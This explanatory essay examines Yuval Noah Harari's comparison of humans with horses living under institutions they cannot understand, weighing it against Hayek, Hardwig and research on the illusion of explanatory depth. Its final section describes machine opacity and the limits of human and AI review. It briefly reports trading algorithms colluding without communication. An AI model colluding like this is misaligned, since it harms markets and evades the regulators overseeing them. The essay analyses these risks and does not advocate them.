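# Could humans come to depend on machine-run institutions they cannot understand? Harari's comparison with horses

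## What does Harari claim about humans and horses?

Since January 2026, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari has compared humans with horses in talks about artificial intelligence (AI). He expects AI systems to take over much of finance, law and administration, and thinks they may make these so complicated that no human can understand them. People would then live among such systems as horses live with human money. Money determines who owns a horse and where it lives, but no horse can understand what money is. This can be called the incomprehension argument, and it would apply even if everyone kept a job. It differs from the better-known redundancy argument, which holds that machines may make human labour worthless, as engines did to the labour of horses.

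Harari received his doctorate from Oxford in 2002, has lectured in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yuval Noah Harari*. His books have sold more than 50 million copies. The best known are *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *Nexus*, a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. Academics have received his books less warmly than the public has, according to Wikipedia's article *Yuval Noah Harari*. In his introduction to a conversation with Harari, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein said that the bestsellers have one major topic, cooperation. Harari's argument about horses develops from that topic.

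An institution here means a lasting set of rules, records and roles through which strangers cooperate. At a bank, for example, the saver and the borrower never meet, but the bank's ledger and contract law let the saver's money pay for the borrower's house. Courts and currencies are also institutions.

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with delegated authority, rather than only answering questions, such as a program that a firm permits to buy and sell shares on its account. Harari uses the word more loosely, for anything that makes decisions and has ideas of its own. In Jiménez Barca's interview *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he contrasted agents with tools such as a knife, which cannot decide whether its owner uses it to murder someone or cut salad. His example of a machine with ideas was AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016 by inventing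 a new way to play.

In a machine-run institution, AI systems make most of the important decisions, regardless of who holds formal authority. A bank with a human board would qualify if AI agents decided its loans, prices and trades and the directors only signed the accounts.

### How the claim changed between 2023 and 2026

Harari first made the argument to The Guardian in November 2023, without comparing humans to horses or any other animal. He said finance is the ideal field for AI "because it's only data", and asked what would happen if AI began to create financial devices that no human could understand. He compared these with the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a security that pools many loans and sells claims on the repayments. Few people understood CDOs before the crisis of 2007–08, and according to Harari, regulators supervised them badly for that reason. He said AI could devise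 products "orders of magnitude more complex".

At this stage, Harari feared a financial crash during which nobody would know what was happening. He called the risk catastrophic but not existential in itself, though he thought a crash could threaten civilisation indirectly if it set off wars. He wanted fairly conventional remedies: powerful regulators who could react quickly to new dangers, and AI safety institutes that hired people who understood what AI might do to finance.

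Six months later, Harari described the worry in political terms at the innovation summit of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. He was speaking with Cecilia Skingsley, in a conversation that BIS dates to 7 May 2024. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) quotes him as saying that "maybe one percent of the population" really understands how the financial system works. He argued that if nobody understood it, including presidents, prime ministers and central bankers, democracy would end, because a large part of politics concerns the economy and voters could no longer hold anyone to account for it.

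Harari offered the one per cent figure as a guess, and the argument would hardly change if the true figure were a tenth of that or ten times as much. The important change is from a few people understanding a system to none, because while a few understand it, everyone else can at least ask them about it and put them in charge of it.

Harari compared humans with horses on 22 January 2026, at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a session titled *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. The World Economic Forum (2026) has published the audio and dig.watch (2026) a transcript. Harari's prepared speech was mainly about whether states should recognise AIs as legal persons. He made the comparison afterwards, in reply to Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session. Tracey was worried about students who overuse ChatGPT and asked how universities could keep humans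 thinking. Harari replied that critical thinking is still sound advice for now, but that people should prepare for a time when AIs have created a financial system that the machines understand and humans do not.

Harari said that a horse can see one human hand it over to another for a few shiny gold coins, but cannot understand the idea of money. In ten years, he said, perhaps no human at Davos would understand finance, because AIs would have invented financial devices that are "just mathematically beyond the human capacity of the brain".

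This is a much stronger claim than the one about CDOs. A product can be obscure because nobody with the right training has studied it, and a regulator could fix that by hiring more staff. The comparison with horses describes a limit on the capacity to understand, which more staff would not remove.

In *The next 50 years*, a talk that Harari gave later in 2026, the horse understands even less than the one he described at Davos, which at least saw the coins. It sees "trees, fields, barns, and humans" and does not know that a financial system exists, although inflation and market prices shape its life. Harari added that human brains would fall behind because AI-run finance would operate at great speed and without sleep or holidays.

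He also made two separate forecasts in this talk. The first is that the "vast majority" of people will have almost no capacity to comprehend the systems of economic and administrative control that AI produces. The second is that the number of people who understand high-level finance, already a small fraction of humanity, could approach zero within a decade. The first describes something like a worse version of the present, while the second would put people in the position of horses, which have no minority of experts to turn to.

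Harari has made stronger claims about finance itself. In *Harari y la inteligencia artificial*, published in September 2026, the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador reported that he had agreed with Elon Musk, in an interview with the editor-in-chief of The Economist, that money will disappear within ten years. He also expected AIs to take control of the financial system. If both forecasts came true, people would struggle to understand whatever had replaced money, rather than money itself.

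In October 2026 a video clip circulated in which Harari used a cow instead of a horse for the comparison. According to IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари*, a Russian-language report of 19 October, Harari said that a cow knows humans exist but knows nothing of money, markets or exchanges, although its life depends on them. He said that animal-rights campaigners would fail if they tried to explain the stock exchange to it. A report by the Indian news agency IANS, which Prokerala carried as *'We are the cows of future'* (2026), quotes him as saying "We are the cows of the future" and adds interest rates and bond markets to the things a cow cannot understand. Both are second-hand accounts of a short clip, so their exact wording deserves less weight than the Davos transcript.

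The campaigners do add something, because in the earlier versions a listener could suppose that a patient teacher might close the gap. Here the campaigners are on the cow's side and try to teach it, but it still cannot understand. A system is opaque when people cannot follow its workings, which can result from secrecy, lack of training or the nature of the system. In 2023 Harari's example was a kind of security that some people did understand. By October 2026 he was describing a limit of the mind, and he had broadened his claim from new financial products to markets and administration in general.

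### Why Harari expects machines to run institutions

The comparison rests on a theory of human power that Harari held before he became interested in AI. As he explained it in an interview with the IMF in December 2024, humans can cooperate in unlimited numbers, while chimpanzees can cooperate only in very small numbers, because human strangers will trust each other if they believe the same stories. Money is the most successful of these stories. People can't eat or drink a banknote, but a stranger will give bread for it as long as everyone believes that the next stranger will too.

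Stories of this sort need written records once many people are involved. In Harari's view, states, churches and banks consist of the words in law books, scriptures and ledgers. At Davos he called the use of words to get strangers to cooperate humanity's "superpower". On this view, an AI that handles words and records better than people do can also operate the institutions people have built from them.

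Harari calls AI a "bureaucratic native". He argued in *The next 50 years* that no human can remember all the laws of a country or track all the transactions in a market, but an AI can. In his view, people have run these systems so far only because nothing else on the planet could take them away: "We are bad at finance, but horses are even worse." In the October clip, as IsraelInfo reports it, he makes the same point by saying that humans were born in the forest and AI in the office.

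Harari argues that an AI does not need a body to be powerful. He spent much of a talk at the Milan Leadership Forum answering the objection that an AI dropped in a jungle could not mine iron or build an army of robots, and so could never be truly powerful. As Neely (2026) summarises his reply in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, every intelligence needs surroundings that suit it, and over thousands of years humans have made themselves surroundings where words achieve what once took muscle. A banker who has never held an axe can have a forest felled by sending the right paperwork through the financial system, and an AI that can produce the same paperwork could do the same.

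Harari made a similar case in the 2026 Tanner Lecture at Linacre College, Oxford. According to Video Highlight's summary of the lecture, *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, he compared people to the ancient microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen and so made the world fit for other kinds of life. He argued that people have likewise filled their world with data and made it fit for AI. Harari expects machines to take over decisions such as those on bank loans, university admissions, prison sentences and military strikes. They would not need to rebel, because they would be working inside the offices that already make these decisions.

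Harari cites social media as evidence that the process has begun. In the twentieth century, newspaper editors decided which ten of the day's million events would reach the front page, and so what millions of people would discuss. Algorithms now do this on X, TikTok and Instagram, and no parliament voted for the change. This is the best evidence in the talks that machines can take over a central role in an institution by default, since it has already happened. It is weaker evidence of how far they might go, because the companies that own these platforms still choose what the algorithms maximise, and ranking posts is a narrower task than running a court or a central bank.

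Neely, who advises companies on technology and AI governance, thinks Harari's forecasts come "with more elegance than evidence". But Neely accepts a narrower point. If a company lets a system's output settle decisions, release money or grant permissions, the system already has power inside that company, whether people call it an agent or a tool. This framing is helpful because we can ask which decisions a system can already trigger without a human signature, and need not resolve the philosophical dispute about agency.

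The picture of the native bureaucrat gives a reason to think that AI could run institutions, but much less reason to think that nobody could understand the result. An AI that memorises every law of a country does not make those laws harder to read. To argue that people will not understand such institutions, Harari appeals to mathematical complexity and speed, but in these talks he mostly asserts that these will exceed what the human brain can follow, without showing how.

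### Samuel Butler's version of 1863

Long before Harari, the English writer Samuel Butler warned that machines might put people in the place of domestic animals. In June 1863, while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand, he published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press* of Christchurch. Half in jest, he applied the ideas of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and that people were breeding their own successors by making machines more beautiful and delicate every day and giving them more power to regulate themselves. He predicted that humans would in time be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

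Butler expected people to be better off domesticated by machines than in their present wild state. He reasoned that humans generally treat their horses, dogs and cattle kindly because they benefit from doing so, and that machines would have the same reason to treat humans kindly. They would need humans to feed them, repair them and help produce their young. But he ended by calling for people to destroy every machine. He added that if anyone said this was impossible, it would prove that human servitude to machines had already begun.

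Butler's argument does not involve incomprehension. His humans are subject to machines because the machines have become superior and people cannot do without them, whether or not anyone understands a steam engine. His machines also need human hands, which gives people some security. Harari's version lacks this security, since *The next 50 years* describes corporations with no human executives, shareholders or trustees. Butler's letter also separates having no say from being treated badly, because a horse can be well kept and still have no say.

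### The argument in five premises

Harari presents the comparison as a warning and never sets it out step by step. A fair reconstruction has five premises, of which he states the first three and implies the other two:

1. Institutions that horses cannot understand govern their lives. *(Stated.)*
2. AI will come to run human institutions. *(Stated, with conditions.)*
3. These institutions will become too complex for any human to understand. *(Stated as a possibility.)*
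4. People will depend on them all the same. *(Implied.)*
5. Those who depend on what they cannot understand have no say in how it treats them. *(Implied, though Harari states a narrower version.)*

Harari concludes that people will have no say in how machine-run institutions treat them, and will relate to those institutions as horses relate to human ones.

Harari qualifies the second premise in his talks. At Davos he said that AI will take over the legal system "if laws are made of words", and in *The next 50 years* he said that AIs will likely take over law and finance if people give them legal power. He told an audience in London on 5 October 2026, in a conversation that The Nerve published as *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), that humans are still in control and can stay there if they make the right decisions. He usually qualifies the third premise with "maybe" or "could".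 That premise also needs the words "any human", because if the institutions became too complex only for most humans, the people who did understand them might have a say on behalf of the rest, and the conclusion would not follow.

In the fourth premise, depending on a system means relying on it and being unable to give it up without severe harm. Harari does not argue for this premise directly, but he gives some reasons to believe it. At Davos he asked the audience to choose between a human financial adviser with a life story and an AI adviser with better advice, and clearly expected them to follow the AI. He also asked what a country would do if American AIs invented financial devices that its own regulators could not understand. The country could open its markets to them or cut itself off from the American financial system. Both examples suggest that people and governments would give up understanding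 step by step, each time for a good reason. But the examples are hypothetical, and they explain why someone might start relying on such a system without showing that they would be unable to stop.

The fifth premise is the most general and has the least support in the talks. In 2023 Harari said that if no human can understand a financial system, no human can regulate it, and at the BIS he said that voters who cannot understand economic decisions cannot hold anyone accountable for them. These claims are about regulators and voters, but the premise covers every kind of influence, including control, which is the ability to set a system's goals, correct its conduct and stop it. Someone might at least be able to stop a system without understanding how it works.

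In London Harari gave a different reason for the same conclusion. He said that no less intelligent entity is known to control a more intelligent one, and gave the example, "Chickens don't control humans." This argument would apply even to a machine whose every step people could follow, so it cannot support the claim that people lose their say because they don't understand the machines.

Horses appear only in the first premise, and the conclusion about people would follow from the other four without it. They are an example of a creature that lives its whole life under institutions it does not understand and has no say in, which makes the fifth premise easier to believe. But this is a single example, and horses differ from people in many ways besides what they understand, so it cannot show that horses are powerless because they do not understand these institutions.

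Harari's claim is therefore a forecast supported by an analogy. The analogy shows that such a relation is possible, but the forecast that people will enter it rests on the second, third and fourth premises, about which horses provide no evidence. Each additional step also makes a forecast less likely to be right. Suppose someone gives the second premise a probability of 80 per cent, and each later one 80 per cent if those before it hold. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. That is more than enough to justify concern, but well short of the certainty in "We are the cows of the future".

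## Do people understand the institutions they depend on now?

Harari's third premise is that AI-run institutions will become too complex for any human to understand. One objection is that institutions became this complex long ago. No one understands the whole of the world economy, or even of a large bank, yet people vote, change jobs and take companies to court. If failing to understand a system were enough to put people in the position of horses, they would already be in it.

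### Nobody knows how to make a pencil

In *I, Pencil*, the best-known version of this point, the American free-market campaigner Leonard Read (1958) argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil. The cedar came from California and Oregon, the graphite from Ceylon and the clay from Mississippi. The eraser needed Italian pumice and a rubber-like substance made from rapeseed oil. The loggers needed saws, rope and coffee, so steelworkers, hemp growers and coffee pickers helped make the pencil too. Everyone involved, including the president of the pencil company, knew only a small part of this, but American factories made about one and a half billion pencils a year.

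Read wanted to persuade people that governments should leave the economy alone. That conclusion is open to dispute, but his description of the pencil does not depend on it.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how people can cooperate while knowing so little. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Firms then use less tin or switch to substitutes, whose prices also rise. Perhaps only a handful of people know what happened to the tin, but tens of thousands respond as they should. Hayek compared them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He added that much economic knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold, and that no central office could collect it all.

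Hayek thought it was a great strength that people can use a market without understanding it. If they had to understand it first, a society could use only as much knowledge as one mind can hold. He believed the same was true of language and most of culture, where people rely on "formulas, symbols, and rules whose meaning we do not understand".

Like Harari's horse, the buyer of tin is therefore affected by distant events without knowing about them. But unlike the horse, which is sold for gold coins and has no part in setting its price, the buyer knows what a price is, can decide how to respond to it, and changes it slightly by doing so.

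### Trusting other people's reasons

Hayek's buyers can manage without knowing why the price of tin rose. In other cases people need to know whether something is true, and have to take somebody's word for it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could have investigated any one of them, but not all, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

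Hardwig argued that such beliefs can still be rational. A layperson may be unable to do the necessary research, judge its quality or even follow it, but can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for the belief. Someone who refused to rely on experts at all would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who relied on them.

Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. One author, William Bugg, told him that building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number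 in their own paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the physical theory if the results had required it.

Hardwig saw two ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or the knowledge belongs to the community of researchers and not to any one of them. The second description fits what can be called shared understanding, in which each person understands a part and can consult the others about the rest, and which making pencils and running banks and courts all depend on.

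But Hardwig added the condition that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient can trust a doctor who trusts a cardiologist who trusts a clinical trial, but only if somebody ran the trial. This matters for Harari's argument because an economy that few people understand can meet the condition, while one that no human understands would meet it only if an AI could be the one who has the evidence.

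Hardwig's account does not rule that out, because he defined experts by the sustained inquiry behind their views, and a machine could in principle carry out such an inquiry. But the inquiry would be hard to check. Hardwig conceded that a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and that the expert is the one who can judge whether an objection is any good. Other experts are the layperson's main protection, because they can test the argument themselves and catch a colleague who is biased or lying. If no human could assess an AI's reasons, everyone would be a layperson and every second opinion would have to come from another AI. The AI might meanwhile understand people rather well, an imbalance that the economist Markus Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding.

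### How people overrate their own understanding

People also tend to think they understand more than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil established this for everyday devices in experiments published in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. The researchers first taught participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their scores were lower.

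Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overconfidence about mechanisms the illusion of explanatory depth. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

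One explanation is that people confuse being able to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works while trying to connect a phone to it. This person wants instructions and has no interest in short-range radio waves. A customer who has used a bank account for thirty years could easily confuse that experience with knowing how banking works.

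There is also some evidence about government policies, which are more like institutions than household devices are. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes findings by Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman. People asked to explain in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and more moderate in their views. Asking people to list reasons for their preferences did not have these effects.

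In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. He notes that scientists may not be so different, yet science still works.

These findings support the objection, because they show people getting by with very little understanding. But they also give a reason to worry. People who already believe they understand an institution have no obvious way to notice if it becomes harder to understand, so they might be among the last to find out. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make this worse, because people tend to mistake what they can easily look up for what they know.

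### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people need to understand a system to improve it. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards or away from the centre. French students took part in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, after seeing the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. Each student then predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

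The wheels' average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The highest possible speed was about 154. The average test score hardly changed, at 4.6 out of ten for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This made little difference to the wheel's speed. The speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the centre of mass lies, but only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both. Those whose theory covered only one factor learned more about that factor and less about the other.

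When Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, they found more mixed support for the view that technology can improve faster than people's understanding of it (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The wheels again became faster. But the researchers also graded the participants' written theories, which improved from the first person in a chain to the fourth, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were related to neither the quality of the theories nor the speed of the wheels. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them. So the experiment shows that people can improve a device without doing better on a particular test of understanding, but it doesn't show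 that they understood the device no better.

The wheel is also unusually easy to improve without understanding it, because everyone sees its speed after every attempt. A bank that relaxes its lending rules may wait years to learn whether this was a mistake, and by then the economy may have changed as well.

That delay matters because understanding becomes most useful when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point about traditional skills. People can copy a technique for generations without knowing why it works, as long as their surroundings stay the same. If the usual materials run out, or an old tool has to do a new job, they will often need to know why the technique works to adapt it. Similarly, a bank's staff can follow its rules for decades without knowing their purpose, but in a crisis someone has to decide which rules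 the bank can safely break.

### Is the figure of one per cent right?

Harari cited no source for his guess that one per cent of people understand the financial system. Asking people whether they understand it would produce inflated answers because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one can explain how things work. Researchers would have to ask people to explain some part of the system, and the result would depend on which part they chose.

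Far more than one per cent of people could explain what a higher interest rate does to the cost of a loan. Nobody understands every important market, product and regulation and how they all interact, and Hayek's argument implies that nobody ever could have done. Harari's figure must refer to a level of understanding between these two, such as that of a competent professional. One per cent of the world's eight billion people would be 80 million, roughly the population of Germany and more than enough to staff every central bank, regulator and financial newspaper in the world.

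Harari forecasts that the number of people who understand the financial system could approach zero within a decade. No one understands the whole system now, so the forecast describes something new only if it means that important parts of the system would lose the last people who understand them.

Harari sees this as the latest stage of a long decline. In *The next 50 years* he argued that an average hunter-gatherer 50,000 years ago understood daily life much better than an average person does today. Plants and animals shaped most of hunter-gatherers' lives, and they knew these well, even though they could not explain diseases or animal migrations as modern science can. Modern lives are shaped by law and global finance, which few people understand.

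He offers no evidence for this, and the existing evidence is mixed. Högberg and colleagues associate bow hunting with a lifetime of hands-on learning and real causal understanding, which fits Harari's picture. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites research by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on people who prepare manioc, a starchy root. They follow steps handed down by earlier generations and clearly do not know why some are necessary. Manioc growers are farmers, so this does not directly test Harari's claim, but it suggests that small societies also depended on practices they could not explain.

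Still, modern people have one advantage in this comparison. They can ask an accountant to explain a tax bill, while a hunter-gatherer who did not understand a disease had nobody to ask.

### Is AI just another market or bureaucracy?

The political scientist Henry Farrell, of Johns Hopkins University, takes the objection further. With the statistician Cosma Shalizi and other co-authors, he has argued that large AI models are social and cultural technologies, which we should compare with markets and bureaucracies rather than with intelligent agents. He discussed this view with Tim Sahay in the November 2026 podcast interview *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*.

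According to the introduction to the interview, markets and bureaucracies work like a "lossy JPG" of society, an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. The price of tin reduces thousands of decisions to one number, and a tax office reduces a household to the entries on a form. Farrell sees a large AI model as another such summary, made from what people have written. If so, people have lived among huge, impersonal processors of information for centuries and have worked out ways to govern them, such as competition law and rights of appeal.

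Farrell is also sceptical that AI will transform society quickly, since earlier industrial revolutions took decades to have their effects. If he is right, Harari's ten years is too short, and legislators and courts will have more time to adapt.

Farrell's comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks rule by impersonal systems would be new. It answers Harari less well, because markets and bureaucracies have people inside them. As the introduction puts it, the pictures they produce "both depend on and go beyond the knowledge and decisions of individual people". A trader knows why she sold and a tax official knows why he rejected a claim, even if neither can see the whole. If AI agents made the trades and decided the claims, as well as doing the summarising, the result might still work much like a market or a tax office, but fewer people inside it could explain what it had done.

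Farrell does not think people govern these systems well now, either. He describes an ideal, taken from the American philosopher John Dewey, in which scientists understand the cause of a problem, the public understands its consequences, and each learns from the other. He thinks the politics of AI lacks this arrangement, so people angry about data centres have no institution through which to act on their anger.

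### Who understands a mortgage?

The main reply to the objection is that somebody now understands each part of an institution, and that other people can question, dismiss or sue that person. For example, a couple in England who borrow £250,000 over 25 years at a fixed rate of 5 per cent can check on a calculator that they will pay about £1,461 a month, and that they would pay about £1,611 at 6 per cent. They do not need to know much more, because other people know the rest.

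| What someone has to know | Who knows it | What the couple can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What they can afford each month | The couple | Borrow less, or sell the house |
| What the house is worth | A surveyor | Pay for a second opinion, or sue for negligence |
| Whether the seller really owns it | A solicitor | Claim against the solicitor's insurance |
| How likely they are to fall behind | The bank's credit analysts | Try another bank, or complain to the ombudsman |
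| Where the bank gets the money, and what it does if interest rates rise | The bank's treasury staff | Very little, but a regulator can question and fine the bank |
| Why the central bank chose its interest rate | The committee that sets it | Vote for members of Parliament, who can question its governor |

Nobody in the table understands the whole mortgage. The solicitor may know nothing about interest-rate risk, and the governor of the central bank has never heard of the house. The couple's influence also shrinks further down the table. They can dismiss their solicitor at any time, but they can influence the central bank only through elections, where their votes will hardly affect the result. They are far from having full democratic control, but they still have much more say than a horse, which can neither hire a solicitor nor vote.

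The arrangement has weaknesses even without AI. Each person understands one row, and problems can arise between the rows, as they did when complex securities spread the losses on American mortgages before the crisis of 2007–08. Hardwig's argument also implies that each part needs more than one person who understands it. If the only three people who understand how a bank covers its interest-rate risk all work for that bank, a regulator can question them but has no good way to check their answers. Shared understanding could therefore fail even while a few people still understand each part.

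The objection defeats the simplest version of Harari's argument, in which people become like horses because the systems around them are too complicated for them to understand. Such systems have long been too complicated for nearly everyone, and people have not become like horses. The third premise is also too weak if it is only that no human will understand the whole of an AI-run institution, since no human understands the whole of an institution now.

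A stricter version of the claim could still be true, namely that no human anywhere will be able to explain why some important part of an institution did what it did. If the bank replaced its credit analysts with an AI system whose reasons nobody could follow, the couple could still complain to the ombudsman. But when the ombudsman asked why the bank had turned them down, nobody at the bank would know.

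## Why would institutions run by machines be harder to understand?

Parts of some real institutions already work like the imaginary bank whose staff could not explain why its AI system refused a mortgage. Harari expects such systems to become opaque because of their speed and mathematical complexity. Other causes include decisions by firms and governments.

### What machines run today

The ranking of posts on social media is probably the clearest case, because people could not do it by hand. X's For You feed draws on posts from accounts a user follows and from the rest of the platform. According to xAI's *x-algorithm*, a description of its published code, a neural network based on the company's Grok model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or otherwise engage with each post. The post's score is a weighted sum of these predictions. Engineers designed the system, but no person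 decides which posts a particular user will see.

Much trading is automatic as well. In the currency market, where $9.5 trillion changes hands every day, algorithms are "dominating" trading by funds and other investors, according to an industry report described in *Algos Are 'Dominating' Buy-Side Currency Trading, Report Says* (Johnson, 2026). Many such programs follow instructions that people wrote, such as splitting a large order into small ones, so automated trading need not involve AI, but it increasingly does. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, covered the technology in its February briefing on supervising algorithmic trading because firms had extended their use of AI.

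Private investors now have AI agents too. The American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026. By 29 September, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for them, and agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day, according to Robinhood (2026). Those uses presumably include looking up share prices, so the number of trades was probably much lower. Robinhood then announced agents built into its own app. The customer must approve each trade unless they turn that requirement off, and the agent can spend only the money in a separate account.

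Other agents handle everyday business. Meta's Muse can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*). To do such work, Muse and OpenAI's competing agent, Dot, can get access to a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

None of these examples is an institution run entirely by machines, because X's managers choose what the feed should maximise and Robinhood's customers choose a strategy and a spending limit. But machines make most of the individual decisions within these limits, so we can already see what makes their decisions hard to follow.

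### Three kinds of opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithms. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret. People may lack the training to read it. The third kind arises with machine learning, where even a trained reader with full access to the algorithm may be unable to follow how it reaches its decisions.

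X's feed has all three. In 2023 Twitter, as the company was then called, published part of its ranking code. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by researchers at New York University, noted that the release lacked important parameters, the model's weights and the data. The company could have ended this secrecy by publishing more.

Most users could not read the code themselves, but somebody else could read it for them. Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, found a file that listed how much each kind of response counted towards a post's score. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered 75 times as much.

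These numbers show part of the company's policy. Suppose the system predicts that a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. The like adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the score, and the reply adds 0.01 × 27 = 0.27. A post that provokes a few people to reply can therefore score higher than one that many people like without replying. Anyone who thinks this rewards quarrels can object to the weight of 27 given to replies.

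Nobody can object to the prediction of 1 per cent in the same way, because it comes from a model and no one wrote down the rule that produced it.

### Rules that nobody wrote

A bank's written rule might require staff to refuse a loan if the repayments would exceed 40 per cent of the applicant's income. A machine-learning system contains no such written rule. It starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program gives it past applications, compares the system's predictions with whether the borrowers repaid, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the system may predict defaults well, but usually no single parameter stands for income or anything else a loan officer would recognise.

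Burrell's example was a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain that an 8 has two loops and a 7 has a horizontal bar. The network recognised the digits well without dividing the task into steps like these. Burrell concluded that mathematical optimisation over many variables does not match the way people reason.

Engineers can record everything such a network computes. But Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, points out that they often cannot turn the record into a faithful account of why the system made a complex decision. They may be able to tell a rejected applicant which facts mattered, or what change would have reversed the result, without knowing how the system reached it. If a language model writes out its reasons, those are also outputs of the model, so someone has to test whether they describe what caused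 the decision.

X has moved further towards learned rules. By 2026, xAI had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the ranking system. These features were facts about users and posts that engineers had selected as relevant. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Elon Musk promised in January to publish the ranking code and update it every month with notes for developers. Publishing the code lets outsiders inspect it, but the move to learned rules makes it harder to tell from the code why a post appears.

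### More decisions than anyone can read

Some systems are hard to follow because they make so many decisions, even though each one is simple. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each use of Robinhood's tools could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day. Checking all 30 million uses in one day would take more than 10,000 reviewers.

A firm can check a sample instead, which works well for common mistakes but badly for rare ones. Suppose one action in a million is seriously wrong, or 30 a day. A team that checked 1,000 random actions a day would take nearly three years, on average, to find one. The firm could also search the records for anything unusual, but somebody would first have to know what a serious mistake looks like.

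Brunnermeier expects the same problem with new financial products. AI makes them almost free to create, while the people who review prospectuses and ratings still work at human speed. Other AI systems could do the reviewing, but if they are all copies of one model, they will tend to miss the same things, and agreement among a hundred of them would be little more evidence than the judgement of one. Even if the reviewers are different, people still need some reason to trust judgements they cannot assess.

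### Machines that deal mainly with machines

Even machines that each follow a simple rule can together do something nobody intended. Suppose two booksellers let programs set the price of a rare book. One always charges 30 per cent more than its competitor, and the other always charges 1 per cent less. Each time both programs respond, the price rises by about 29 per cent. A £20 book costs about £250 after ten rounds and more than £3,000 after twenty. Someone who inspected only one program would find no mistake in it.

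Anyone who knew both rules could work out what was happening. In a market with thousands of learned and changing strategies, no one has the full set of rules, and the rules may change before anyone can collect them. A price movement would result from how the systems responded to each other, so even a perfect account of one system would not explain it.

Such systems can also learn to cooperate without being told to. Brunnermeier cites work by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji in which trading algorithms coordinated with no communication or explicit intent. A regulator who suspects human traders of collusion can look for emails, but these algorithms would leave none, and perhaps nobody intended the collusion.

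Systems may also move together because they are alike. Robinhood's trading agents will be available to millions of people, who choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). If many agents read the same bad news in the same way, they could all sell at once. The Bank of England is testing whether such herding could make sell-offs worse (Insurance Journal, April 2026). In June its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that AI "could amplify volatility" and that AI agents might need new rules (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

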